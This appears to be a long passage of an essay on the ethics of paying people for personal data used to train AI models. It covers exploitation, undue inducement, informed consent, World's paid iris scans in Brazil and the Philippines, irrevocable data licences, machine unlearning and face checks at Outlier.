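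The philosopher Joe Horton denies that the exploiter was morally free to offer no deal at all. In his example, as Muñoz retells it in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Bob needs $1,000 to save his eyesight, and you will pay it only if he works in your sweatshop 16 hours a day for 100 days. His work is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could demand many fewer hours and still break even. Horton thinks we must spare people serious harm if we lose nothing by it. Doing nothing for Bob would therefore also be wrong. The developer in the invented case could pay up to $200 an hour without losing money. But most people who sell a phone call don't face serious harm without the money, so Horton's principle would protect only those who do.

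Muñoz objects that an exploiter cannot always break even, and prefers to give up the assumption that a permissible act must be better than a wrong one. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save one or both, but either rescue would crush your arms. You may keep your arms and save nobody. Yet it would be wrong to save only one, although that is better than saving none, because the loss of your arms excuses you from attempting a rescue but doesn't excuse you for saving one child when you could save both.

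Similarly, a developer may choose to buy nothing, but this does not entitle it to buy on unfair terms. The parallel is imperfect, since saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from you, while paying $105 instead of $20 would cost the developer another $8.5 million. But the developer would still come out $9.5 million ahead, so it could hardly claim hardship.

Ferguson defends many cheap deals without relying on the non-worseness claim. He argues that since people may give away their property or labour, they may also sell it for less than a fair price, and a buyer who pays that price does them no wrong. His example is an old smartwatch, worth about $75, which he thought of selling to a neighbour for $20 before deciding to give it to her. The argument holds only if the seller's consent is valid, and fraud, wrongful threats or pressure that stops people from thinking clearly would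 make it invalid. If Ferguson is right, whether the sellers were wronged depends on whether they understood what they were selling, and not on their 5% share in itself.

Even if a deal is wrong, it may be a mistake to stop it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* describes an employer who wrongs a worker by paying unfairly low wages, and argues that third parties should still not intervene, since the job is the worker's best option. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a buyer or seller has a monopoly, a rule against extreme prices may produce a better offer instead of no offer.

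Simon Rippon, who writes about organ markets, doubts that an extra option is always harmless to people who can refuse it. A cashier at an isolated petrol station may be safer without a key to the safe, because robbers gain nothing by threatening someone who can't open it. In the version of the argument that Mainz discusses, if poor people were allowed to sell a kidney, nobody might be willing to relieve their debts until they had sold one.

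Mainz thinks such pressure is unlikely with data. He says that where prostitution is legal, governments do not normally expect poor citizens to try it before they get support. But an official can ask for data much more easily than for sex. Khera describes how welfare claimants in India already had to share data or lose their benefits. Nobody offered to buy the data, but the claimants faced the kind of pressure that worries Rippon.

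### "They take my data anyway"

Many sellers assume that companies will take their data whatever they do, so they may as well be paid. Neon made this its sales pitch. These sellers compare the payment with losing their data for nothing, rather than with keeping it.

Suppose you would pay $30 to keep an hour of your conversation private, and a company offers you $20 for it. If the company would otherwise have recorded you without paying, accepting the offer cuts your loss from $30 to $10. If you could otherwise have kept the conversation private, accepting leaves you $10 worse off. So a person's agreement to sell shows only that they expected to be worse off without the deal. Someone who wrongly believes their privacy is already lost may accept a price they would otherwise have refused.

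The right baseline depends partly on what the company would have done if it had not paid. OpenAI would still have used the chats that its contractors read, but Ramelio Hill's calls would probably not have been recorded. The baseline also depends on what the company had a right to do. If a man takes apples from your tree every autumn and this year leaves $5 on your doorstep, you are better off than last year, but he may still owe you for the apples. Some unpaid collection is easier to defend. Mainz treats a free social media account as barter, in which people get a service in return for their data. When users understand and accept that exchange, a payment on top improves a legitimate deal. But if a company had no right to the data, people were entitled not to have it collected, and a small payment should not count as a favour.

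A company that threatened to take people's data unless they sold it, with no right to take it, would be coercing them by Ferguson's definition, however good the price. Neon makes no such threat, because it is other companies that already "know everything". Neon profits from people's resignation, but profiting from someone else's wrongdoing is not always exploitation. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The case would be different if the wrongdoing had also lowered the price people were paid for their data. Developers who already hold millions of hours of speech taken without permission may have little reason to pay more than $20 for another hour, and on Steiner's account they would then be exploiting the people who sell to them.

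*Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (Wenner and Gray, 2026) criticises philosophers who treat an unjust background as fixed and ask only how to behave within it. Its cases are sweatshops and drug trials in poorer countries. Multinational companies and research sponsors help to create the conditions in which people accept their offers, so measuring the benefit of an offer against those conditions is misleading. Similarly, a developer that buys some data and takes the rest without paying can't fairly call a $20 payment generous by comparing it with paying nothing.

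AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a small-scale example of exploitation at Outlier, a platform that pays people to write questions for AI models and judge the answers. Workers who ran out of time on a task could abandon it or continue at a reduced rate. One worker said people saw the reduced rate as "better than nothing", which was true by then, but they faced that choice because of a time limit Outlier had set. A worker in Britain called John earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work and spent another 12 hours on unpaid training. His average pay was therefore $11.25 an hour, which was below the minimum wage.

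Anyone who objects to a 5% share should object more to unpaid collection. A developer that took the 100,000 hours without paying would leave the people in them with no share of the gain and, by their own valuation, $10 worse off each. It would be strange to close the marketplaces while leaving unpaid collection alone.

Mark Graham, who studies digital work at the University of Oxford, criticises the work as a dead end, an objection that would hold even if the pay were fairer. None of the AI trainers AlgorithmWatch interviewed saw the job as a career, and the sociologist Milagros Miceli told the organisation that the skills they learn are mostly useless outside the project. This hardly matters to someone who sells a few recordings on top of a regular job, but people who depend on the work lose time they could spend learning something that pays better later. John stopped taking tasks and is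 now writing a doctorate. Many of the others are single mothers, or women looking after elderly relatives, who took the work because it fits around the people they care for, and they may have nothing better to move on to.

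## Undue inducement

An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks they accept. It differs from coercion because it involves no threat, and it is nearly the opposite of exploitation. A critic who thinks $20 is too little for an hour of recorded conversation wants the developer to pay more, while someone worried about undue inducement would find $105 more dangerous than $20. The same payment can still raise both worries, as the Venezuelan's $5 for selfies did, because it was trivial to the buyer but a lot of money to him.

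### Emanuel's conditions

Most thinking about undue inducement comes from medical research, where ethics committees often limit payments to volunteers. Ezekiel Emanuel, an American bioethicist, considers worries about undue inducement almost always mistaken. According to Stuart Rennie's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* in Bioethics Today, Emanuel and his co-authors call an inducement undue only if it offers something highly attractive, undermines the person's judgement and so leads them to accept a serious risk to their fundamental interests.

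The serious risk matters most, because if a committee has already rejected every study with unreasonable risks, bad judgement cannot lead anyone into one. Emanuel therefore concludes in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that a trial meeting the other ethical requirements "inherently cannot create the possibility of undue inducement". Rennie points out that researchers running a low-risk study could then offer "whopping big sums of cash" with a clear conscience. A large payment for something safe is a good deal for the participant, so this implication is less awkward than it sounds.

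In a Kenyan study of the kind Emanuel has in mind, researchers infected healthy adults with malaria, kept them in a guesthouse for up to 25 days, treated those who fell ill and paid everyone about $20 a day. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* (Chi, Owino and colleagues, 2022) reports that the money was one of the main reasons people wanted to join, and that some were visibly disappointed when they could not. But Kenyan review bodies had approved the payments, and volunteers took a quiz to check that they understood the study.

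Chi and colleagues also report the objection that review committees make mistakes. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) reports Emanuel's answer that this would be a failure of the review system, not undue inducement. That answer is fair, but it assumes there is a review system.

Data marketplaces generally have no independent ethics review. American rules on research ethics mainly cover studies that the government funds or that support an application to sell a drug or medical device, and buying recorded phone calls to train a commercial model usually falls into neither category. Privacy law sometimes requires a company to assess the risks of how it uses people's data, but the company writes the assessment itself. So Emanuel's reason for not worrying about undue inducement does not apply to most sales of intimate data. The worry could still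 be misplaced if the risks are small or the payments are too low to cloud anyone's judgement.

Koplin, Skeggs and Gyngell (2022), in *Ethics of Buying DNA*, argue that anyone who objects to companies' payments for genetic data as undue inducement has to show that such inducements are a moral problem, that sellers face more than minimal risks, and that the payment is large enough to tempt them. One company proposed to pay about $21, which Koplin and colleagues think is probably too little to tempt sellers. Most payments for phone calls and film of housework look similarly modest to someone with a regular job in Chicago, but they may look large to a seller with no other income.

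### Paying patients to join a trial

Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether money impairs judgement in 1,296 patients who were deciding whether to join one of two real medical trials. One trial compared ways of helping people with depression to stop smoking, and the other encouraged hospital patients to walk. According to Physician's Weekly, the team randomly varied the payment for taking part. In the smoking trial, 22% of patients agreed to join for nothing, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. In the walking trial, the money made no clear difference, with 45% agreeing to join for nothing, 48% for $100 and 43% for $300.

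About half the people who joined the smoking trial for $500 would therefore probably have refused without the money. Such a payment is meant to persuade people to join, so this alone is not evidence of undue inducement. Halpern's team also asked patients to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. People who see more risk are normally less likely to join, so if the money made them overlook danger, their ratings should have affected their decisions less as the payment rose.

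The ratings' influence did not fall enough to meet the standard for undue inducement that the team had set in advance. A similar test on income found no sign that the money disproportionately drew in poor people. Higher payments also had no significant effect on how risky patients thought the trials were, how well they understood them or how long they spent reading about the risks.

In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, a commentary on the trials, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) objected to how Halpern's team defined undue inducement. Many ethicists think an inducement is undue when it distorts how people see a risk, but the main test measured how much the risk they saw affected their decision. If $500 persuaded a patient that a dangerous trial was safe, the patient would give it a low risk score and join, and the decision would look like good judgement in the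 main test. Higher payments did not significantly change patients' risk scores, which partly answers the objection but does not prove that payment had no effect on them.

Ngo and colleagues also questioned the limit Halpern's team set for undue inducement. If 40% of unpaid patients join when they see little risk but only 25% when they see a lot, their odds of joining (the chance of joining divided by the chance of not joining) fall from 0.67 to 0.33, a factor of 2. If 40% of paid patients join however much risk they see, the payment has cancelled that whole effect, and the team would have called it undue. But if the unpaid figure had fallen only to 26%, the factor would have been 1.9, and the team would not have called the same payment undue. The team admitted that it had no evidence that 2 was the right limit.

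The results were well inside the limit. The highest value consistent with the data was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial, although the team claimed only that its conclusion would hold with limits as low as 1.6 and 1.8. Ngo and colleagues themselves doubted that payments of $100 to $500 were undue, and suggested that people who want to restrict payments should say what would count as undue.

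The smoking trial is the more useful of the two because nearly half its patients thought it carried some risk, compared with fewer than a tenth in the walking trial. Neither trial was especially dangerous, though. They are good evidence that a few hundred dollars need not distort people's judgement of a modest risk that somebody has explained to them, but many people who sell their data get much less explanation.

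### Paying students to eat insects

Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, studied how people inform themselves before they accept an unpleasant offer. American students could earn either $3 or $30 by eating whole insects. They knew that chance had decided the sum, so they had no reason to take a high offer as a warning. Most of them then chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. Of those offered $3, 81% chose the encouraging video, compared with 89% of those offered $30. Higher pay made people more likely to seek encouraging information, as critics of large payments predict.

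Ambuehl then checked whether the students had made a mistake. After deciding, they had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then name the smallest sum for which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to do it for $30 and now wanted at least $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with slightly less than a tenth of those at $30. This is partly because $30 makes up for more disgust than $3 does. When Ambuehl removed any influence that the payment or the video might have had on the sums students named, the higher payment increased both losses and gains.

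A regulator might still want to allow the $3 offer and forbid the $30 one. To see whether that could make sense, let G be the students' average gain at a given payment and L their average loss, and suppose that the regulator counts each dollar lost as w times as important as a dollar gained. The offer does more good than harm if

G > w × L

In Ambuehl's main analysis, the $3 offer passed this test only if w was below about 0.22, and the $30 offer failed it only if w was above about 11. Anyone who cares enough about losses to forbid the $30 offer must therefore forbid the $3 offer too.

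In a second experiment, 58 students in Germany could take a payment of €20 to €80 in return for a 50% risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they picked one of two computerised advisers, a bold one that leaned towards accepting and a cautious one that leaned towards refusing. Students picked the bold adviser 30% of the time when the payment was €30 or less, and 47% of the time when it was €70 or more.

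Here the money also seems to have distorted the students' beliefs, since those who were better paid put their average chance of escaping the loss at 57% when it was 50%. Yet bad decisions became only slightly more common, and a cap on pay was again never the best policy. Ambuehl got the same result from another 348 students, even when the loss came three months after the payment.

People can prefer encouraging information without their judgement being clouded. Someone offered $3 to eat a cricket loses little by wrongly refusing, so it makes sense to look for reasons to refuse. At $30, a wrong refusal loses them more, so it makes sense to look for reasons to accept. In a further experiment where students had a lot of information to search through, higher pay made them work harder to find out whether they should accept.

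These experiments seriously challenge the view that a sale can be acceptable at a low price and wrong at a high one. But the students soon discovered what they had agreed to, and the worst that could happen was eating mole cricket or losing €100. A person who sells recordings of their voice may not find out for years whether it was a mistake. Ambuehl wants researchers to repeat the experiments in real markets, and the market for personal data would be a good place to start.

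Al and colleagues defend a limit on payments for a different reason. They accept that money does not usually distort people's view of the risks, but worry that some people who understand the risks and do not want to take part will do so anyway because they need the money. Until there is better evidence, they would limit incentives for joining medical trials to about €100, not counting expenses or compensation for time and trouble.

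That exception would make a large difference to payments for data. A robotics company that pays someone to film two hours of housework is mostly compensating them for their time. An iris scan takes seconds, so nearly all of a payment for one would count as an incentive.

### Paid iris scans in Brazil and the Philippines

Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, began scanning people's irises in Brazil in November 2024. By the company's count, at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo had taken part by February 2025. *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (Ferreira and do Carmo, 2025) reports that they received cryptocurrency worth about R$600 ($105), part of it immediately and the rest in monthly instalments over a year. Brazil's monthly minimum wage was R$1,518 in 2025.

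In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, banned the company from paying for scans but did not ban the scans themselves. The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens* notes that Brazilian law requires consent to be "free, informed [and] unequivocal". The ANPD reasoned that money could interfere with a free decision, especially for people who were vulnerable or in need. According to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*, the ANPD considered the case particularly serious because people could not have their data deleted or withdraw their consent. The company replied that it exchanges no money or tokens when it verifies someone, and that it permanently deletes the images of their eyes.

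When the company asked for 45 days to change its app, the ANPD refused. Miriam Wimmer, the director handling the case, argued that many people agreed to be scanned out of financial need without weighing the risks, BitNotícias reported. World then paused its scans in Brazil. It later proposed to pay people only for referring others who then got scanned. In August 2025 the ANPD rejected that plan because money would still be central to the process, and it kept the ban in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.

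The sellers whom Ferreira and do Carmo interviewed differed in their motives and in how much they knew about the project. Débora, who was 51, saw a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Her son Bruno already owned some and thought an iris scan was much like the face recognition his bank used. Gisele, who went with her two daughters, had researched the project beforehand and said that "most people do it for the money". A resident of Heliópolis, one of São Paulo's largest favelas, was about 60 and also did it for the money, but had no idea what the company did. Some sellers later had trouble using the app that held their tokens.

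In July 2026 São Paulo's public prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's cloud business in Brazil. *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026) reports that the prosecutors allege the iris scans mainly targeted poor people, in outlying districts and busy places near metro stations. They also say that Tools for Humanity kept rewarding people through benefits in its app after the ban. They want the court to forbid paid scans permanently, order the deletion of the data and award at least R$240 million for harm to the public. That minimum equals about R$600 for each of the 400,000 people scanned, roughly what each received for the scan.

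*MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the company told the newspaper Estadão it keeps no biometric database of Brazilians. The company said it splits the data into fragments and sends them to academic institutions abroad, which do not keep them after verifying the person. In 2025 it had said that universities and other third parties store the anonymised data. Either the system or the company's account of it seems to have changed.

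The Philippine privacy regulator went further than the Brazilian one, ordering Tools for Humanity in October 2025 to stop processing personal data through its app and scanners in the country. Its grounds included consent made invalid by "undue influence", a lack of information, excessive collection of data and a risk of irreparable injury (BusinessWorld, *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*). The company had been offering cryptocurrency worth between 2,000 pesos and about $100 at 31 sites (Ronda, 2025, *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*). The regulator described the danger as "consent by necessity, not choice" (Daily Tribune, 2025, *NPC*). The company said that it does not buy, sell or store biometric data, and prepared to ask for reconsideration (Daily Tribune, 2025, *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order*).

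World has also had difficulties in Spain, Portugal, South Korea and Argentina. The Brazilian and Philippine regulators both held that the payment itself undermined consent.

### Need, risk and ordinary wages

For many people in São Paulo, the offer clearly met Emanuel's first condition, since a visit that took minutes paid R$600, about 40% of the monthly minimum wage. Paying in instalments made the offer somewhat less tempting to anyone who needed the whole sum at once.

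It is harder to show that the money undermined people's judgement. The Heliópolis resident did not know what the company did, but perhaps nobody had explained it. When do Carmo visited a scanning shop in the same favela, an employee led her towards the machine before she could raise her concerns. People who get no explanation would know just as little if the payment were R$50. Gisele, by contrast, had looked into the project and still wanted the money. To find out whether R$600 impaired anyone's judgement, researchers would have to offer people different sums and compare what they understood, as Halpern's team did with patients.

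How serious the risk was depends largely on how the company's system works. People cannot replace their irises if a usable copy leaks, but the danger may be slight if the company deletes the images and nobody can reassemble the fragments. An independent body could have checked this before the first shop opened. The ANPD required an impact report from the company only during an investigation that began after the launch in Brazil.

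Emanuel's argument also makes it look odd that Brazil banned only payment for the scans. The ANPD should not have allowed even unpaid scans if they were seriously risky, and if they were reasonably safe, it is unclear what harm the R$600 did. Ambuehl's results raise a similar doubt because a ban on payment is a cap of zero, though the lowest payment for eating insects in the study was $3. The Philippine order avoids this difficulty by stopping unpaid scans as well.

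The ANPD could reply that people who get scanned without being paid presumably want to prove online that they are human, and may accept some risk for that, while payment brings in people who have no use for the proof. But R$600 is useful to those people, quite possibly more useful than a World ID is to most people, and the ANPD would need a reason to leave that out when weighing the risks and benefits.

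The ANPD's reasoning is more convincing about information and permanence. Consent is doubtful at any price if people are poorly informed and cannot take their data back. This is a good reason to require a proper explanation and a right to deletion, whether or not the company pays.

Its reasoning about need would also apply to much ordinary work. Wages influence people's decisions to become miners, roofers or motorcycle couriers, and influence poor people most. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher whom Koplin and colleagues cite, argues that paying people to take part in risky research is morally no different from paying a high salary for a dangerous job. Jose Amelito Belarmino II, the Philippine regulator's deputy commissioner, said that consent compromised by "the lure of compensation" stops being a genuine choice, according to CoinGeek's *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt data processing*.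 Taken literally, that would invalidate most employment contracts, and making couriers work for nothing would not protect those who ride in heavy traffic to pay the rent.

A courier does have protections that a person selling an iris scan lacks. A courier can escape the danger by quitting, while someone who regrets a scan may be unable to get the data back. Governments also set and enforce safety rules for dangerous jobs. But these differences would justify safety checks on all iris scans, including unpaid ones.

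People who take a job because they need the money are normally bound by the contract, while Brazilian privacy law requires that consent to the use of biometric data be freely given. This difference may justify the ANPD's decision legally, but it does not show that people who would have taken the R$600 are better off without it.

Al and colleagues' argument supports the ANPD better than Emanuel's does, because it does not require anyone to misjudge the risk. It covers someone who dislikes the idea of being scanned and understands what a scan involves, but agrees to one to pay a bill. There is something sad about that choice, and it is reasonable to want fewer people to face it. But after a ban on payment, the person still has the bill, and the company may still collect the same scans for nothing, which should trouble anyone who worries about exploitation.

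A compulsory week's wait between the offer and the scan would help someone whose judgement the money had clouded, because they would have time to calm down and read about the risks. Someone who needed the R$600 for rent would still come back a week later, so the regulator would have to decide whether the scan is safe enough to allow.

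## Consent to uses that cannot be foreseen or undone

Most accounts of valid consent require competence, freedom and understanding. A competent person can weigh up the decision, unlike a small child or someone very drunk. A free person faces no threat and has an acceptable way to refuse. A well-off adult who sells their phone calls for a fair price after a week's thought easily meets these two conditions, but may still misunderstand what they are selling.

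Patients can give informed consent to an operation without knowing how anaesthetics work, as long as they know what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what will happen if they refuse. Similarly, someone selling a recording needs to know who will have it, what they may do with it and whether the seller can ever stop them.

Kled, the marketplace that bought a film of a walk in Cape Town, refuses to answer the first of these questions. In its *Trust Center*, Kled promises AI developers that it will never name a buyer unless a court orders it to, and says that fewer than 1% of its employees can match a buyer's code to a company. The policy protects developers from competitors who might guess their plans. But Kled also says it complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's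 top court ruled that people who ask are normally entitled to know who received their data.

### Known, hidden and unknowable risks

Suppose a seller gets $200 for some recordings and would lose $10,000 if they leaked. If nothing else matters, the sale is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 2%. A seller who knows the chance is 1% can sensibly accept, and a later leak would be bad luck rather than a flaw in the consent.

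If the marketplace knows that the chance is 10% and doesn't tell the seller, the seller is accepting an average loss of $1,000 in return for $200. Their consent is defective because they lack a fact that the buyer has and that would have changed their decision. The marketplace can fix this by telling them the chance.

Something like this happened at Neon, the app that pays for phone calls. Soon after its launch in 2025, reporters at TechCrunch found that they could get other users' phone numbers, transcripts and recordings from its servers. Some transcripts seemed to come from secretly recorded in-person conversations. Neon took the app offline and told users by email that it was adding extra security, but not that their calls had been exposed. The company has since returned with $25 million in funding and has promised to do better.

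Other risks are unknown to the buyer too. In 2005 volunteers began reading out-of-copyright books aloud for LibriVox, a free audiobook library. Ten years later researchers turned nearly a thousand hours of their readings into LibriSpeech, a collection for training speech recognition. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) found in *TEDI* that half the speech recognition papers they looked at used LibriSpeech. No consent form in 2005 could have warned the volunteers about this use, though most of them probably don't mind. Hutiri and colleagues also note that a voice can reveal health and emotions, and nobody can say how much a future model will infer from an old recording.

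People can sometimes consent to uses they can't foresee. The half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a medical research project, let scientists use their samples for studies that nobody had thought of when they joined. Their consent is reasonable because the project allows only health research in the public interest and they can withdraw. They don't need to predict each study if they can rely on someone to turn down the bad ones. People who sell their data need similar protection, and whether they have it depends largely on the licence.

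### What the licences allow

The licences reported for Neon and Kled are worldwide, exclusive, irrevocable and transferable, so the seller cannot cancel them and the company can pass its rights to a firm the seller may never have heard of. At its launch, Neon also claimed the right to use recordings in media "now known or hereafter developed", so it asked for consent to uses that did not yet exist.

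An exclusive licence also costs the seller money, because only the marketplace can then charge several developers for the same recording.

Enrico Bonadio, a law professor at City St George's, University of London, reads such terms as letting the companies do almost anything with the material permanently, while the seller has no realistic way to withdraw. Kled replied that it vets its buyers. Vetting may well prevent the worst uses, and it is the closest equivalent here to UK Biobank's checks. But sellers cannot judge how strict the vetting is when they don't know which buyers passed. Kled advertises that it supplies governments as well as AI companies and research institutions, and someone happy to help a speech laboratory may not want to help a foreign police force. A company can also change its vetting policy after the sale, when the seller can no longer cancel.

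A shorter licence solves only part of the problem. The actor Adam Coy sold one year's use of his likeness for $1,000, and later found it promoting medical supplements. An actor hired for an ordinary advertisement sees the script first and can turn it down. Coy gave up that chance when he let others use his likeness to say new things. A contract can rule out the uses an actor is likely to worry about, such as pornography or tobacco, but it is hard to list every embarrassing product in advance.

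### The right to withdraw

Under the GDPR, people who have consented to a use of their personal data may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A European seller may therefore be able to withdraw from a licence labelled irrevocable. The company can try to avoid this by relying on another legal ground, such as needing the data to carry out a contract. American federal law has no general right of this kind. Brazil's regulator banned payment for iris scans partly because people had no way to withdraw.

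Withdrawing consent works only if everyone who has a copy of the data deletes it. A licence can require this. When Sony's AI research division moved FHIBE, a collection of photographs for testing whether AI treats people fairly, to a new host, it ended the licences of those who had already downloaded the collection and told them to delete every copy. A marketplace could reserve the same power in its contracts, though it would still have to trust developers to comply.

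Developers must also be able to find the files they are asked to delete. Hutiri and colleagues examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices, and only a few described how the collectors had handled consent and privacy. Datasets gathered directly from people documented this better than those copied from the internet. Missing documentation does not prove that nobody consented, but a developer needs to know whose voice is in a file to delete it on request.

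Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent also does not make earlier uses unlawful, including training a model. In 2024 the privacy group noyb accused the social network X of "irreversibly feeding" the data of more than 60 million Europeans into its AI, Grok, without asking them, Fortune (2024) reported. That December, guidelines from Europe's privacy regulators suggested that companies may struggle to comply with the law if they trained models on illegally collected data that others can access through the model, according to Fortune (2024). Someone who agreed to a sale and then changed their mind has a weaker complaint than someone whose data a company took without asking.

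### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it. Thousands of other recordings adjusted the same model parameters, and nobody can isolate the changes that came from one recording. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model.

One way to reduce the cost is to split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If one seller withdraws, the developer retrains one model out of 20, which is 5% of the work. But the saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If n people withdraw and their data is spread at random, the average number of models to retrain is

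20 × (1 − 0.95^n)

A developer who splits the data among 20 small models has to retrain about 8 of them after 10 withdrawals, nearly 16 after 30, and almost all of them after 100. Twenty small models also tend to perform worse than one large one.

Most research on "unlearning" therefore tries to adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The results can be fragile. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested methods meant to remove some text from a language model while keeping the model working well. On average, the models retained 21% of what the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had mostly hidden the text instead of removing it.

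Lee and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They suppressed the unwanted material, partly scrambled the model and then trained it to imitate the suppressed version. The result resisted attempts to bring the material back about as well as a model trained without it, and needed 60 to 80% of the computing power that training such a model takes. The method is useful for removing a dangerous skill once, but it takes far too much computing power to repeat for every seller who changes their mind.

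Some speech models can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio even if that voice was not in their training data, so retraining such a model without a seller's calls would not stop it from imitating the seller. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained a model of this kind to respond in a random voice when asked to copy a protected speaker. The developer needs recordings of that speaker to train the model this way.

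How much this matters depends on why the seller wants to withdraw. A seller who fears strangers listening to their calls mainly needs the files deleted, which is possible if the developer can find them. If the seller fears impersonation, the developer has to change or restrict the model. A seller who regrets having helped an AI company may not benefit from either remedy, but their calls probably made little difference to the model.

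### Face checks at Outlier

Consent can also fail when people understand a request but cannot easily refuse it. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which runs the AI training platform Outlier. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each complaint is on behalf of one worker in France, Italy, the Netherlands or Austria, and that no regulator has ruled on any of them. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 workers.

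According to the complaints described in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), workers must repeatedly send identity documents and videos of their faces to a company called Persona, without being told why the checks recur. The article also reports an allegation that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, and that four workers asked for copies of their data and got no answer.

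Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and says it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). It says it needs such tools to prevent fraud, keep clients' projects confidential and pay people accurately. The worry about fraud is reasonable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, and a single check at sign-up would not catch someone who later rented out their account.

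That is a reason to check faces, but it does not show that workers freely agreed. Needing the money does not by itself invalidate their consent, any more than it does in other jobs. But a face scan is not part of grading physics answers in the way that climbing onto a roof is part of mending it. A company that makes pay conditional on something the work does not involve should show that the condition is necessary and that no milder check would do. A short video call with staff might work instead, though it would cost Scale AI more.

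Scale AI takes a different approach with a separate tool that photographs workers' screens about once a minute on some projects. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, found that the company's own notice cites its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, rather than consent. This legal ground requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Workers who refuse the tool lose paid sessions on those projects but can take others. Relying on legitimate interests is more honest than relying on consent, because it leads a regulator to ask whether a picture every minute is excessive instead of whether somebody clicked "agree". For biometric data used to identify people, however, the GDPR requires more than legitimate interests, usually explicit consent.

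Workers may also understand less about the face checks than they think. Vorkul (2026) reports in *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst* that Persona's checks go far beyond confirming identity. Popular AI notes that Outlier's privacy policy allows verification data to be kept for up to two years after a worker's last contact.

### Binding one's future self

A 20-year-old who sells a permanent licence to their voice also decides for the 50-year-old they will become, who may have different values or a public career. Perhaps nobody has the authority to bind their older self so completely. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought that we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, and that this gives us no reason to enforce a choice that ends it.

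Selling a recording is very different from slavery, and people often make choices that bind their older selves, such as having children. Sometimes they make a choice for that very purpose. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. Arguably, she should keep the promise even when he is older and begs her to break it.

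A lifetime licence to clone a voice differs from other lasting choices, such as getting a tattoo or publishing a memoir, because it lets other people keep producing sentences that the seller never said and might find repellent. A tattoo lasts for life unless its owner pays to have it removed, but the owner knows what it looks like and can usually cover it. A memoir is harder to escape, because the author cannot recall the copies and readers may quote it against them decades later. However, the author chose the words and can publish a correction.

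Such a licence is therefore a problem mainly because it lets other people decide on new uses, and less because it is permanent. Permanently selling a film of a walk seems harmless by this standard. Selling a recorded call to train a model that only transcribes speech is closer to publishing a memoir, and reveals less than a memoir if nobody listens to the call. But the licence has to limit the buyer to that purpose, and an irrevocable licence for almost any use does not.

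Developers can fairly reply that they would pay less for data that sellers could take back. If a permanent licence to a voice sells for $1,000 and a revocable one for $100, banning the permanent one costs a 20-year-old seller $900 to protect an older self who may never object. That is a lot to lose, especially for someone who needs the money now.

The law could reduce this cost by letting sellers stop only new uses. A developer could keep the models it had already trained, but could not train another on the recording or make more advertisements with the cloned voice. This right would be weaker than the one some countries give a surrogate, who can change her mind even after the birth, but it would protect people for longer than a licence that merely expires. It would not have prevented the first supplement advertisement, because Coy could object only after seeing it, so he would also have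 needed the right to approve each script.

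## Whether payment degrades intimacy and moral judgement

Many people would feel that someone who sells a conversation with a friend has treated the friendship badly, however good the price and however clear the contract. Sandel's corruption argument tries to justify that feeling. It has four steps:

1. People ought to value some goods in a particular way.
2. Buying and selling these goods expresses a different way of valuing them, or teaches people to value them differently.
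3. This change is a loss.
4. The loss is serious enough to count against the sale.

The second step contains two claims: that a sale expresses the wrong attitude, and that sales teach people a worse attitude. The first might be true even if nobody's attitude changed. Experiments can test the second, for example by measuring whether payment makes people less generous or less honest.

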